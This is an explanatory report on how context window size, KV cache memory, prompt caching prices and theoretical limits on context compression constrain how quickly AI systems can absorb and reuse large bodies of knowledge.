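# How context windows and context compression limit the speed at which AI systems absorb and reuse knowledge

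## What it means for a model to absorb a body of knowledge

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mainly during training, which ends before most people use it. Afterwards, it can draw on last week's research paper or a company's internal files only if it receives that text, or a condensed form of it, while it works. The context window is the largest amount of text the model accepts at once, and context compression replaces a long text with something shorter that the model can use in its place. Researchers and companies add new text every day, and many users and programs need the same material at the same time. How quickly AI systems can absorb and reuse new knowledge therefore depends partly on how much text fits in the window and how much information compression preserves.

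### How a model reads text

Software splits text into units called tokens before a language model processes it. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and longer words are split into several tokens, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The ratio varies with the model's vocabulary, the fixed set of tokens it uses. A million tokens hold about 750,000 words by OpenAI's rule, but the website AI Toolbox puts the figure at about 555,000 for recent Claude models. Token counts for the same text can thus differ by about a third between models, and the corpus sizes below are no more exact than that.

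A model stores what it retains from training in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), which presents an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed training text, attributes models' broad knowledge of the world to this stage.

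Text that arrives after training takes a different route. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of these layers contain an operation, attention, by which each token draws on the tokens before it. The model computes three vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j up to and including i, and gives token j the share

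a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over the same tokens. The shares add up to one. The result at token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share. In "The committee rejected the plan because it was too expensive", the token "it" can in this way take up information from "plan".

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change while the model writes its answer, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token of input. The first pass over the input, called the prefill, fills the cache before the model writes anything. The model then produces the answer one token at a time, and attention reads the cache at each step. If many requests begin with the same text, the provider can keep the cache for that text and skip its prefill in later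 requests, which is called prompt caching.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the context window to a working memory, separate from the model's training text. Instructions, documents, earlier turns of the conversation, tool descriptions and the model's answer all take up room in it. The leading models of late 2026 accept about one million tokens. Anthropic lists that figure for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's model page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000.

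A model's usable context length, the input length up to which it still does a given task at a stated accuracy, can be far shorter than its stated window. The stated window is therefore a poor guide to how well a model works when the window is full, and usable length is more informative. In data up to June 2025 from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted one million tokens and kept 80% accuracy on two long-input tests up to about 877,000 tokens. Llama 4 Scout accepted ten million but fell below 80% at fewer than 500 tokens. Products add their own limits. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Sonnet 5 has a million-token window in the Cowork application, but at 500,000 tokens the application compacts the conversation, replacing its earlier parts with a summary.

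### Taking in, condensing and applying

Absorbing a body of knowledge can mean any of three things, and a system may do well at one and badly at another.

Taking text in means passing it through the model, by prefill or by training. This is fast. OpenAI allows customers in its highest usage tier 40 million tokens a minute on GPT-6 Astra, so a corpus of 100 million tokens could go through in two and a half minutes. But it would have to be split across at least 96 requests, each containing a different part of the corpus.

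Condensing material means shortening it while keeping what later work will need. The compression ratio is the length of the original divided by the length of its replacement. Whoever condenses a text seldom knows which details future questions will require. Changing the format alone can produce a large ratio. In an essay on very long contexts, Epoch AI calculated that screenshots of a person's computer, at two frames a second and 250 tokens a frame, use up a million tokens in about half an hour and about 11 million in six hours. Epoch AI estimates that a person reads and thinks roughly 100,000 tokens of text in a day, so writing the day out in words would compress it about a hundredfold. Epoch AI also raises the objection that a text summary loses tacit knowledge, the feel for how to do a task.

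A model applies material when it uses it to solve a problem whose answer the text does not contain. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model does a new task from material in its context, with no change to its weights. Finding and repeating a sentence from a long document is much easier than applying it, and a model that can do this may still be unable to use the sentence in a proof or a design.

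de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024), in *AstroMLab 3*, provide a case where the steps came apart. They trained a small model, with 8 billion weights, on about 250,000 astronomy preprints together with some textbooks and Wikipedia articles, and then on millions of questions and answers that they had generated from the papers. The model scored 80.9% on a multiple-choice astronomy test, level with GPT-4o, a far more general commercial model. The team had kept the review articles behind the test questions out of the training data, so the score does not come from memorizing those articles. Yet the model could not reliably name a paper's first author from its identifier, although the training had included questions of exactly that kind. It had taken in the bibliography along with the astronomy and kept only the astronomy. More passes over the data might have fixed this, the team thought. As for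 the third step, a multiple-choice test of established knowledge leaves open whether the model could do anything new with what it had learned.

### Four places where knowledge can sit

| Place | How text gets in | How the model reads it | How it changes | Who can share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training adjusts them | They take part in every computation | Another round of training | Everyone who uses that model |
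| Context | Prefill | Attention over the tokens present | Different text in the next request | One conversation; others must send the text again |
| Compressed cache | A model or a training procedure turns the text into a short set of vectors | Attention, as over a shorter text | Someone extends or rebuilds it | Copies of the same model |
| Outside store | Anyone with access saves a file | Only the passages that a search places in the context | Someone edits the file | Any person or model with access |

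Training knowledge into a model's weights is slow to arrange, though the computation itself can be short. The first training stage of the astronomy model took 10 hours on 1,472 graphics processing units. A growing corpus needs repeated training runs, and each run covers only material available before its cutoff date. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026), which appeared in August, describes a training set made from 1.8 million scientific papers, none later than January. Customers of GPT-6 Astra cannot change the model's weights at all, because OpenAI lists fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data, as unsupported. The model's knowledge ends on April 30, 2026, so later information has to reach it by one of the other routes.

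A model can use new text as soon as it enters the context, but loses it when the conversation ends. Prompt caching avoids a second prefill of the same text but doesn't free any space in the window, because the text Anthropic caches for a customer still counts toward the limit.

A compressed cache is meant to keep knowledge as immediately available as it is in the context, at a fraction of the length. Some methods produce soft tokens, which are learned vectors that stand in for a longer stretch of text. Others use gradient descent to fit a short KV cache to one document, so that the model answers as it would with the full cache; this report calls the result a trained cache. Epoch AI suggests that a learned cache might hold tacit knowledge better than a written summary does, though this is conjecture rather than an experimental result. Compressed caches are harder to share than summaries because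 the vectors work only with the model they were made for, so a company that moves to a new model has to have its caches rebuilt. A written summary is ordinary text, so it can still be used after the move, and it can be kept in the context or in a store.

With an outside store, the model relies on retrieval, in which software searches the store and places only the passages it finds in the context. Claude's "projects" feature does this, according to Anthropic, and Google's *Long context* attributes the technique's rapid adoption to the small windows of earlier models. A store is the most convenient of the four places for a shared corpus, because an edit reaches every reader on the next search. But the model works with only a few passages at a time, so it cannot connect two findings if the search has returned only one of them.

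### How large the bodies of knowledge are

Epoch AI puts *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* at 75,000 words, or about 100,000 tokens, so ten copies fit into a million-token window. Google equates a million tokens with 30,000 lines of code, according to Android Authority. At that rate, a codebase of a million lines comes to 33 million tokens. That is probably too high, since by the rule of thumb of four characters per token, the average line would have more than 130 characters.

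Research papers allow a better estimate. Kandpal and colleagues list 29.3 billion tokens for six passes over 304,048 papers from arXiv, a free archive of scientific papers. One pass is therefore 4.9 billion tokens, or about 16,000 per paper. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counts 2,823,623 arXiv papers from 1991 to roughly the third quarter of 2025, which would total 45 billion tokens at that length. The papers may be shorter, though. *Improving astroBERT using Semantic Textual Similarity* (2022) reports about 4 billion tokens for some 400,000 astrophysics papers, or 10,000 each, which would put all of arXiv at 28 billion.

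Companies seldom publish the size of their archives, so the figure for a company rests on an assumption. If each of 300 employees writes 1,000 words a day in messages, documents and reports for 250 working days, the year's output is 75 million words, or 100 million tokens. Counting everything employees read and think gives a much higher figure. Epoch AI estimates one worker's reading and thinking at about 35 million tokens a year, which comes to 10.5 billion for 300 people, though much of that is duplicated or never written down.

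| Corpus | Tokens | Basis | Windows of one million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novel | 100,000 | Epoch AI | 0.1 |
| A codebase of one million lines | 33 million | Google's conversion rate, in Android Authority | 33 |
| A year of writing in a company of 300 | 100 million | Calculation above | 100 |
| Astronomy preprints, with some textbooks and Wikipedia articles | 3.3 billion | de Haan and colleagues | 3,300 |
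| PubMed Central (biomedical papers), openly licensed part | 37 billion | Kandpal and colleagues | 37,000 |
| All of arXiv to late 2025 | 45 billion | Calculation above | 45,000 |
| Pretraining set of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model | 36 trillion | Kandpal and colleagues | 36 million |

### When a corpus fits

Let N be the number of tokens in a corpus, c the compression ratio and W the usable context length. The corpus fits in one reading if

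N / c ≤ W.

Fitting the company's 100 million tokens into a usable length of one million requires a compression ratio of 100. That length generously assumes that the model works well with a full window. A ratio of 16 leaves 6.25 million tokens, more than six windows. The window must also hold the question and the answer. Anthropic allows up to 128,000 tokens for a single answer, and setting that much aside raises the required ratio to 115.

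A compression ratio of 100 is severe. A hundred million tokens are about 6,250 arXiv papers, and at that ratio each paper shrinks from 16,000 tokens to 160, or 120 words. Abstracts are longer than that. They average about 240 tokens in the collection of Kandpal and colleagues, a ratio of 67, so 6,250 of them would take up 1.5 million tokens and overflow the window. Vectors may carry more information than words in the same number of positions. Whatever the method, c counts in the formula only if the compressed version still supports the intended tasks, since deleting 99% of a text also gives a ratio of 100.

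When a corpus grows, all three quantities change over time. The corpus keeps fitting in the window only if W × c grows at least as fast as N, apart from any spare room at the start. arXiv's computation and language section received 19,485 papers between January 1 and September 11, 2026, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing habits in that field. At 16,000 tokens each, these papers total about 310 million tokens, or 1.2 million a day, which is more than a million-token window can hold. With a compression ratio of 16, the window holds 13 days of the section's papers, and with abstracts alone it holds a little under eight weeks. If submissions kept that pace, the section has added roughly 270 million tokens since GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff in April.

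Relative growth looks easier to keep up with. Kandpal and colleagues found that about half of the reliably dated text in their collection was new since 2020. A doubling in five years is about 15% a year, and stated context windows grew much faster than that between 2023 and 2025. The true growth of text could be slower, because part of the increase may reflect the spread of open licenses. A corpus that AI agents also write to could grow much faster. At 15% a year, a corpus that fits today would probably continue to fit. The main obstacle for arXiv is its current size, since W × c has to rise to 45,000 times the present window to hold it at all.

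If the condition fails, a system can select passages, divide the reading or train on the material. Selection works with a store of any size and suits questions that specify the information needed. It is less suited to a question like "which of our assumptions does this new result undermine?", because the relevant passages may share no words with the question.

To divide the reading, the system gives each of 100 model instances one million tokens and has another instance read their notes. The notes must also fit into one window, so each instance can write at most 10,000 tokens, which is again a compression ratio of 100. This ratio is easier to reach here because the instances know the question and can leave out what is irrelevant to it, but a new question may require rereading the whole corpus. Two facts that matter only together may also be left out of the notes if they are in different portions,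 because each may look unimportant to the instance that reads it.

Training does not require the whole corpus to fit in the context window at once. de Haan and colleagues fed their 3.3 billion tokens to the model in sequences of 8,192, and the weights accumulated the effects of successive sequences. Training is still limited by the capacity of the weights, the cost of each run and the interval between runs, when a shared corpus keeps growing but the model does not learn the additions.

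## The cost of holding text in a context window

Holding text in the context window requires computation for the prefill and memory for the KV cache. In ordinary attention, memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, and computation grows faster. The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish the dimensions needed to calculate either amount, so the examples here use Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released openly in 2024.

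### Memory

Each layer runs attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head works with its own short query vectors. In the simplest design every head also has its own keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values per layer, so 16 query heads share each set. The size of the KV cache per token follows from five numbers:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

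*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 126 layers and 8 KV heads, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the head dimension, the length of each key or value, as 128. At two bytes per number, the usual precision, one token takes up 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about 516 kB, where the first 2 counts one key and one value. A token is about four characters of text, so its cache is more than 100,000 times as large as the text.

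A million tokens need 516 GB of memory, and 100 million tokens, a year of writing at the 300-person company described above, need about 52 TB. Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (2024) works out the same case. Magic, which builds coding models, rounded the total down to 51 TB and divided it by the 80 GB of memory on an H100, an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) common in data centers, to get 638 H100s per user. It made the comparison to promote its own design, which it said needs a small fraction of one H100 for the same length. If all 300 employees query the same archive, they don't each need 638 H100s, because the software can keep one copy of its cache for everyone and only the questions and answers need separate memory.

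Designers have already reduced these figures considerably by having query heads share keys and values. If each of the 128 query heads had its own, the cache would be 16 times larger, over 8 TB for a million tokens. Storing the numbers at lower precision shrinks the cache by another factor of two to four, according to *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study by engineers at Meta. Later models such as DeepSeek-V4 use other forms of attention that reduce memory and computation.

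### Computation

Count each multiplication and each addition as one operation. To compare a query with one earlier key, a head multiplies 128 pairs of numbers and adds up the products, about 256 operations. Weighting that token's value and adding it to the result takes another 256. With 128 heads in each of 126 layers, a new token costs

512 × 128 × 126 ≈ 8.3 million operations

for every token before it. Sharing keys and values among heads saves memory but none of this work, because each of the 128 heads still makes its own comparison.

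The weights require the same amount of computation for every token, however long the input is. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the weights require 2 × 405 billion = 810 billion operations per token. Attention requires 8.3 million operations for each earlier token, so it reaches the same amount at about 98,000 tokens. Beyond that point, attention requires more computation per new token than everything else combined. Magic's formula has half as many attention operations per earlier token, which would move the crossover to 196,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues' larger count is the consistent one, since they count both multiplications and additions for the weights too.

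During prefill, each token attends to all the tokens before it, which is T/2 tokens on average for an input of length T. Total attention work is therefore about 8.3 million × T²/2, so doubling the input quadruples the work.

| Input tokens | KV cache | Operations by the weights | Operations by attention | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4.1 GB | 6.5 × 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^14 | 4% |
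| 128,000 | 66 GB | 1.0 × 10^17 | 6.8 × 10^16 | 39% |
| 1 million | 516 GB | 8.1 × 10^17 | 4.1 × 10^18 | 84% |
| 100 million | 52 TB | 8.1 × 10^19 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 99.8% |

Yang and colleagues measured prefill times with 128 H100s working on one input. Prefill took 3.8 seconds for 128,000 tokens and 77 seconds for a million, about 20 times as long for eight times the text. The GPUs ran at roughly 63% of their peak speed in the longer run, so better software could cut the 77 seconds to about 49 at best.

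At the same efficiency, the 128 GPUs would take seven and a half days to read 100 million tokens as a single input, and they would not have enough memory for the cache. Reading the same text as 100 separate inputs of a million tokens each would take a little over two hours, which makes it attractive to divide the reading among many instances of a model. All of the time saved comes from not comparing tokens in different inputs with each other.

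### Waiting time and the number of users

A GPU must fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. The H100s in Meta's tests could perform up to 800 trillion operations a second but read only 2.4 trillion bytes a second, so they need to do about 330 operations with each byte they fetch to keep their arithmetic units busy.

Prefill easily meets this condition. The whole input is available at once, so the GPUs can fetch a weight and apply it to thousands of tokens. Arithmetic speed therefore limits how soon the user sees the first word of the answer. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, and the GPUs must fetch all the weights and the whole cache again for each token. With a single user, they do about one operation per byte of weights (at two bytes per weight) and 16 per byte of cache. Both figures are far below 330, so memory speed limits generation.

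Yang and colleagues measured the difference on a single machine with eight H100s. When the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the wait for the first token rose from 1.7 to 42 seconds. The time for each later token rose only from 44.5 to 46.3 milliseconds, because the 66 GB of cache is small compared with the weights. Using four machines cut the 42-second wait to 11 seconds but raised the time for each later token to 71 milliseconds, because the machines had to exchange data at every step.

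One user with a long input therefore gets an answer at nearly normal speed once the prefill is over. The provider has a larger problem. It normally produces the next token for many users in the same step, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. Users with different texts each have a cache of their own, which takes up memory and has to be read separately. Meta's eight GPUs hold 768 GB between them. Even at one byte per weight, the model takes up 405 GB, and at most 363 GB remain for caches. That is room for 87 users with 8,000 tokens each, or for five users with 128,000. A single user with a million tokens does not fit unless the cache is stored at lower precision. (Yang and colleagues mention 1,200 seconds for a million-token prefill on such a machine, which is probably a calculation for this reason.)

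*Cartridges* (2025), from the Hazy Research group at Stanford University, reports that one H100 produced about 130 tokens a second across all users when each had 128,000 tokens of context, 1/77 of the rate with shorter contexts. The group attributed the slowdown almost entirely to the size of the KV cache and proposed trained caches as a remedy. When many people consult the same body of knowledge, the number of simultaneous readers can therefore become a problem well before the length of the window does. Sharing one cache eases this problem if the readers all use exactly the same text.

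### The price of reading and rereading

A user has to send the corpus with each new question about it, and without prompt caching the provider charges for a full prefill every time.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the following prices per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which appeared in November 2026: $8 for ordinary input, $10 for input that Anthropic also caches for five minutes, $16 for input that it caches for one hour, and $0.20 for input read from the cache. Reading from the cache is thus 97.5% cheaper than ordinary input, which Artificial Analysis's independent listing, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, rounds to 98%.

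Suppose a company asks 1,000 questions about a corpus of one million tokens. (In practice the corpus must be slightly smaller to leave room for the question and the answer.) Without caching, the input costs 1,000 × $8 = $8,000. With the five-minute cache, the first question costs $10 and the other 999 cost $0.20 each, for a total of $209.80, about a 38th of the uncached cost. Output costs an additional $40 per million tokens, so an answer of 5,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, costs $0.20, as much as reading the entire corpus from the cache.

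Most of this advantage is recent. Anthropic's rate card of August 31, 2026, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), listed cached reading at $1.00 on Claude Fable 5 and $0.25 on Fable 5.1, with ordinary input at $10 on both. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the 75% cut as a way to make long-running agents cheaper. With caching, the 1,000 questions would have cost $1,011.50 on Fable 5. From Fable 5's release in June to November, the price of rereading fell by 80%, while the price of a first reading fell by only 20%.

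OpenAI accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input on GPT-6 Astra and doubles its input and cache prices for the whole request once the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Asking 1,000 questions about a 900,000-token corpus costs $18,000 on Astra without caching and about $1,820 with it, compared with $7,200 and $189 on Fable 5.2. The comparison is approximate because the two companies' models split text into tokens differently. Google charges by the hour to store some caches. Its listed price per million tokens is $0.50 an hour for Gemini 3.8 Flash until the end of 2026, and $4.50 an hour, or $108 a day, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

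These prices are a poor guide to what the computation costs the provider. Anthropic charged extra for long prompts until March 13, 2026, as aicentral reported in *The million token models*. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a request of 900,000 tokens now costs the same per token as one of 9,000. On Llama 3.1 405B, the longer request would take more than five times as much computation per token. Either Anthropic's models use a form of attention that needs less computation, or short requests subsidize long ones, but outsiders can't tell which from the price list.

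### When a cache expires or breaks

Anthropic keeps a cache for five minutes by default and renews it at no extra charge whenever a request uses it. The five minutes start when the request does, so if the model takes four minutes to write an answer, the next question must follow within about one minute. If the answer takes longer than five minutes, the cache expires before the answer is finished. Someone who asks one question every ten minutes with the five-minute setting pays the $10 for a new cache each time, which is more than they would pay without a cache.

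| 1,000 questions on one million tokens, Claude Fable 5.2 | Input cost |
|---|---|
| No caching | $8,000 |
| Five-minute cache, questions less than five minutes apart | $209.80 |
| One-hour cache, questions less than an hour apart | $215.80 |
| Five-minute cache, questions ten minutes apart | $10,000 |
| Five-minute cache, an edit at a random place before each question | about $5,100 |

Keeping a corpus in the cache overnight is inexpensive by comparison. A customer can do this by sending requests that read the cache and produce no output. Sending one slightly more often than once an hour costs about $5 a day, at $0.20 per request.

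When a corpus changes, its cached text can be reused only up to the first difference. Anthropic does not cache files or segments separately. This is because of how attention works: after the first layer, each token's vector contains information from earlier tokens, and the model computes the next layer's keys and values from that vector. Correcting a figure on the first page therefore changes the keys and values of everything after it.

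The cost of an edit therefore depends on its position. Caching a 1,000-token note added to the end of the corpus costs one cent. An edit at the beginning makes the provider process the whole million tokens again, for $10. If edits fall at random places, the provider has to reprocess half the corpus on average, and a question after each edit costs about $5.10. That figure is the best case, because Anthropic lets a customer mark only four points up to which it stores the text, and searches only a limited distance back from each for an earlier match.

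Rereading a growing corpus therefore takes little computation if contributors only append to it, but caching saves little if they keep revising existing text. Placing stable documents first and changing ones last helps. Even a corpus that only grows eventually fills the window, and removing the oldest text, which is at the beginning, invalidates the cache for everything after it. A maintainer can limit the recomputation by removing a large block at once, say 100,000 tokens, which requires only one new prefill.

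Anthropic never shares a cache between organizations, even for identical text, so 1,000 companies that load the same research papers pay for 1,000 prefills. Within one organization, a cache becomes available only when the first response begins. If 100 agents start on the same million tokens at the same moment, none can use a cache and the input costs $1,000. If 99 of them wait for the first response to begin, the total is $29.80. Waiting also uses less of the customer's rate limit, the maximum amount of text it may send in a given time, because tokens read from the cache do not count toward it.

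These calculations cannot show whether a model uses the text it holds. In the test that produced the 77-second prefill, Yang and colleagues measured speed by giving Llama 3.1 405B nearly eight times its maximum supported input of 128,000 tokens. The hardware filled the cache regardless of whether the model could have answered a question about the contents. Similarly, a customer pays the same $8 for a million tokens whether the answer draws on all of them or on a single paragraph.

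## What can be proved about compressing a context

Better hardware and more efficient forms of attention can make long contexts easier to process, but some limits on compression hold for every design. The simplest limit comes from counting how many texts a memory can represent distinctly.

### The counting argument

A memory of b bits has at most 2^b possible states. Suppose a model reads a text and afterwards works from the memory alone. If two texts leave the memory in the same state, the model gives the same output for both, so it can reproduce at most one of them. A vocabulary of D tokens allows D^L different texts of L tokens. A memory that supports exact recall of every such text must therefore satisfy

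2^b ≥ D^L, or equivalently b ≥ L × log₂ D.

A text twice as long needs twice the memory, whether the memory is a summary, a set of vectors or a cache.

The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token of a random string carries about 17 bits. Storing a million of these tokens takes about 17 million bits, or 2.1 MB. If its memory is ten bits too small, a model can reproduce at most one in 1,024 of the possible strings.

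English text is much more predictable. If a language model gives the correct next token a probability p, arithmetic coding, a standard technique, can store that token in about log₂(1/p) bits. Measurements in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) suggest an average of roughly 3 bits per token for Llama 3.1 8B on English books. A million tokens of such text would then fit into about 0.4 MB, and the 100 million tokens of the 300-person company into about 38 MB, provided the reader has the same language model for decoding.

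Llama 3.1 405B uses a 516 GB cache for a million tokens, which is more than a million times as large as the information in the text. The counting argument therefore doesn't rule out a compression ratio of 100, but it does show that a memory of fixed size cannot recall an ever-growing corpus word for word.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned the argument into a theorem about models with a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that the model updates token by token. If the state can take |S| different values, the model's error rate in copying uniformly random strings is at least

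1 − |S| / D^L.

The theorem depends only on the size of the state, so it holds for any number of weights and any amount of computation per token. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The team also constructed a two-layer transformer, the usual type of model with attention, that copies much longer random strings. At each step it finds where the last few tokens of its output occur in the input and writes the token that follows them. The limit doesn't apply to it because its KV cache grows with the input. The cache also grows in hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with some attention layers.

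A model can have enough memory for a task and still not learn to use it. In the team's experiments, an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, never learned to copy strings of 300 letters. Each string contains about 1,400 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits each.

### A lower bound for the KV cache

*Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, even approximating attention requires memory that grows in proportion to the length of the context, although attention only computes weighted averages and does not have to reproduce the text. The result applies to any algorithm that receives n tokens one at a time, with keys and values of length d, and must then give the result of attention to within a fixed percentage. To succeed with a probability of at least 9/10, the algorithm needs memory of order n × d bits, as long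 as d is at least a certain multiple of log n.

The proof shows that an algorithm with much less memory would solve a communication problem using a shorter message than the problem requires. Alice has a table of n rows and d columns, filled with arbitrary zeros and ones. Bob wants the entry in row i and column j, but Alice does not know which entry he wants, and she can send him only one message. A standard result shows that the message must be on the order of n × d bits long for Bob to be right at least two thirds of the time, so Alice can do little better than send the whole table.

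Alice and Bob could use a cache compressor in this way:

1. They agree beforehand on n keys that are nearly perpendicular. The product of a key with itself is about 1, and its product with any other key is at most a small number ε.
2. Alice feeds the algorithm n tokens. Token m has the m-th key, and its value is the m-th row of her table.
3. She sends Bob the contents of the algorithm's memory.
4. Bob adds one more token, whose query is C times the i-th key. Its score is about C with token i and much lower with every other token.

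If C = 2 ln n / (1 − 2ε), token i receives at least n/(n + 1) of the attention. The result is then almost exactly row i of the table, and Bob reads off entry j. The memory was Alice's entire message, so its size must have been of order n × d.

Bob's token attends almost entirely to a single earlier token. The proof therefore shows that sparse attention, which many compression methods rely on, does not save memory by itself in the worst case. To save memory, the algorithm would also have to know in advance which tokens will matter.

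The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it may sound. "Of order n × d" leaves out a constant factor. Alice's table has n × d bits, while a full cache of keys and values at 16 bits per number has 32 × n × d, so a fixed compression ratio of 16 remains possible even for the worst input. The theorem rules out only a memory that grows more slowly than the text. The proof also uses unrealistic dimensions. With Haris and Onak's choice of ε = 0.1, the lemma that supplies the nearly perpendicular keys requires about 18,000 numbers per key at a million tokens, though a better construction might need far fewer. The keys of Llama 3.1 405B have 128. Finally, Alice's table is arbitrary, unlike real text, and Haris and Onak leave open whether memory could grow more slowly than the text for typical inputs.

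### The time needed to compare documents

Some tasks take a long time no matter how much memory is available. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) study the problem of finding the two most similar documents among n. They represent each document as a list of zeros and ones recording which keywords it contains, and measure similarity by the angle between the lists. They prove that no algorithm can solve the problem in time n^(2−ε), for any ε above zero, once n and the number of keywords are large enough. The same is true of finding the two least similar documents, and even of finding a pair close to the optimum.

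The proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is widely used but unproved. The hypothesis concerns problems that require choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions. Roughly, it states that when each condition can involve many variables, no algorithm is substantially faster than trying all 2^n combinations.

Ordinary attention takes quadratic time. Alman and Yu show that a single attention unit, with a small network before and after it, can decide whether any pair of items in a collection exceeds a given similarity. A model whose computation grows more slowly than quadratically cannot do this for every large collection. This limit applies to recurrent models and to every subquadratic approximation of attention, including future ones. Compressing the text by a fixed ratio is still worthwhile. A ratio of 16 cuts attention's computation by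 a factor of 256, although the computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text.

Such comparisons matter to anyone who wants a model to notice connections across a shared corpus, and quadratic time in the number of documents can be practical. The 2.8 million papers on arXiv form about 4 trillion pairs. With 1,000 keywords, comparing two lists takes about 2,000 operations, so comparing all the pairs takes 8 × 10^15 operations, or ten seconds on one H100 at the peak speed in Meta's tests. Far more computation is needed when keywords are not enough and a model has to read both papers. At 16,000 tokens per paper, reading every pair would mean processing about 1.3 × 10^17 tokens, about 3,500 times the size of Qwen3's pretraining set.

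### Compressing without knowing the question

Most users don't need exact recall. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, studies the least memory needed to keep errors below a tolerated level. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply it to caches, shortened prompts, recurrent states and agents' notes. In each case, a system replaces everything the model has read with a memory of at most B bits, then answers a question Q from that memory. The aim is to minimize the average loss in the answers for a given B.

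Let Y be the correct answer and H(Y|Q) the uncertainty about it, in bits, for someone who knows the question but has not read the text. Colaco and Lahjouji derive the bound

probability of error ≥ (H(Y|Q) − B − 1) / log₂(number of possible answers).

How far a text can shrink therefore depends on the task. The answer to a yes-or-no question takes one bit, while an exact quotation may take thousands.

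In a directory of 1,000 random ten-digit telephone numbers, each number carries 33.2 bits of information. If the compressor is given in advance the user's question about one number, it can store that number in 34 bits and discard the rest. Otherwise, the memory has to cover all 1,000 numbers. A memory of 10,000 bits has on average only 10 bits for each number, and setting B to 10 in the formula gives an error rate of at least 67%. Answering every question correctly requires about 33,000 bits.

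Colaco and Lahjouji say that not knowing the question increases the memory required by H(Q), the number of bits needed to specify the question. This cannot be right in general. Specifying one of 1,000 entries takes 10 bits, but in the example the memory requirement rises from 34 bits to about 33,000. Alice's problem is similar, since one bit would have been enough if she had known which entry Bob wanted.

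For small cases, the best achievable result can be calculated exactly. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024) search all the ways of replacing a prompt with a shorter one for the smallest average loss at a given average length. They treat a compressor as a table of probabilities, one for each possible replacement. The loss is a linear function of these probabilities, so the problem is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. On artificial prompts of zeros and ones, most existing compressors were far from the optimum. Only the team's own method, which sees the question and adapts the length to it, did better than the best possible compressor that does not see the question.

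Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, proved a similar separation for attention itself. They describe each token by its effect on the attention result across the questions that may come, and calculate how much these effects vary in each independent direction. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be these variances. If the compressor keeps K tokens and may change their weights, the smallest mean squared error it can guarantee is of order

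- (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / K if it knows nothing about the questions, and
- (the sum of all but the K/3 largest λ) / K if it knows how likely each question is.

Keeping a random sample of the tokens already achieves the first of these. So if attention is sharp enough to single out individual tokens, no method that ignores the questions can offer a better general guarantee than random sampling. The team constructed caches that a compressor can halve without any error if it knows the distribution of questions, but every compressor without that knowledge makes nearly the largest possible errors on some questions.

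This rules out a universal compressor that preserves any text for any later use. But the compressor does not need to know the exact question. The second guarantee requires only the distribution of questions, and the team shows that partial knowledge of it also helps. A company with a record of what its employees usually ask therefore has some of the information a good compressor needs. Real caches may also be easier to compress than the constructed ones. On a long-document test, the team cut the cache of Qwen3-32B by a factor of 21. Even random sampling scored 34%, compared with 37% for the full cache, a difference well within the margin of error.

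### How much weights and vectors hold

Lower bounds give the memory a task requires, and experiments can show how much of a model's storage is usable in practice. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random token strings, which contain no patterns to learn. A model can predict such strings better than chance only by memorizing them, so the team could measure how many bits each model had memorized. The total stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per weight, however many strings they added. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

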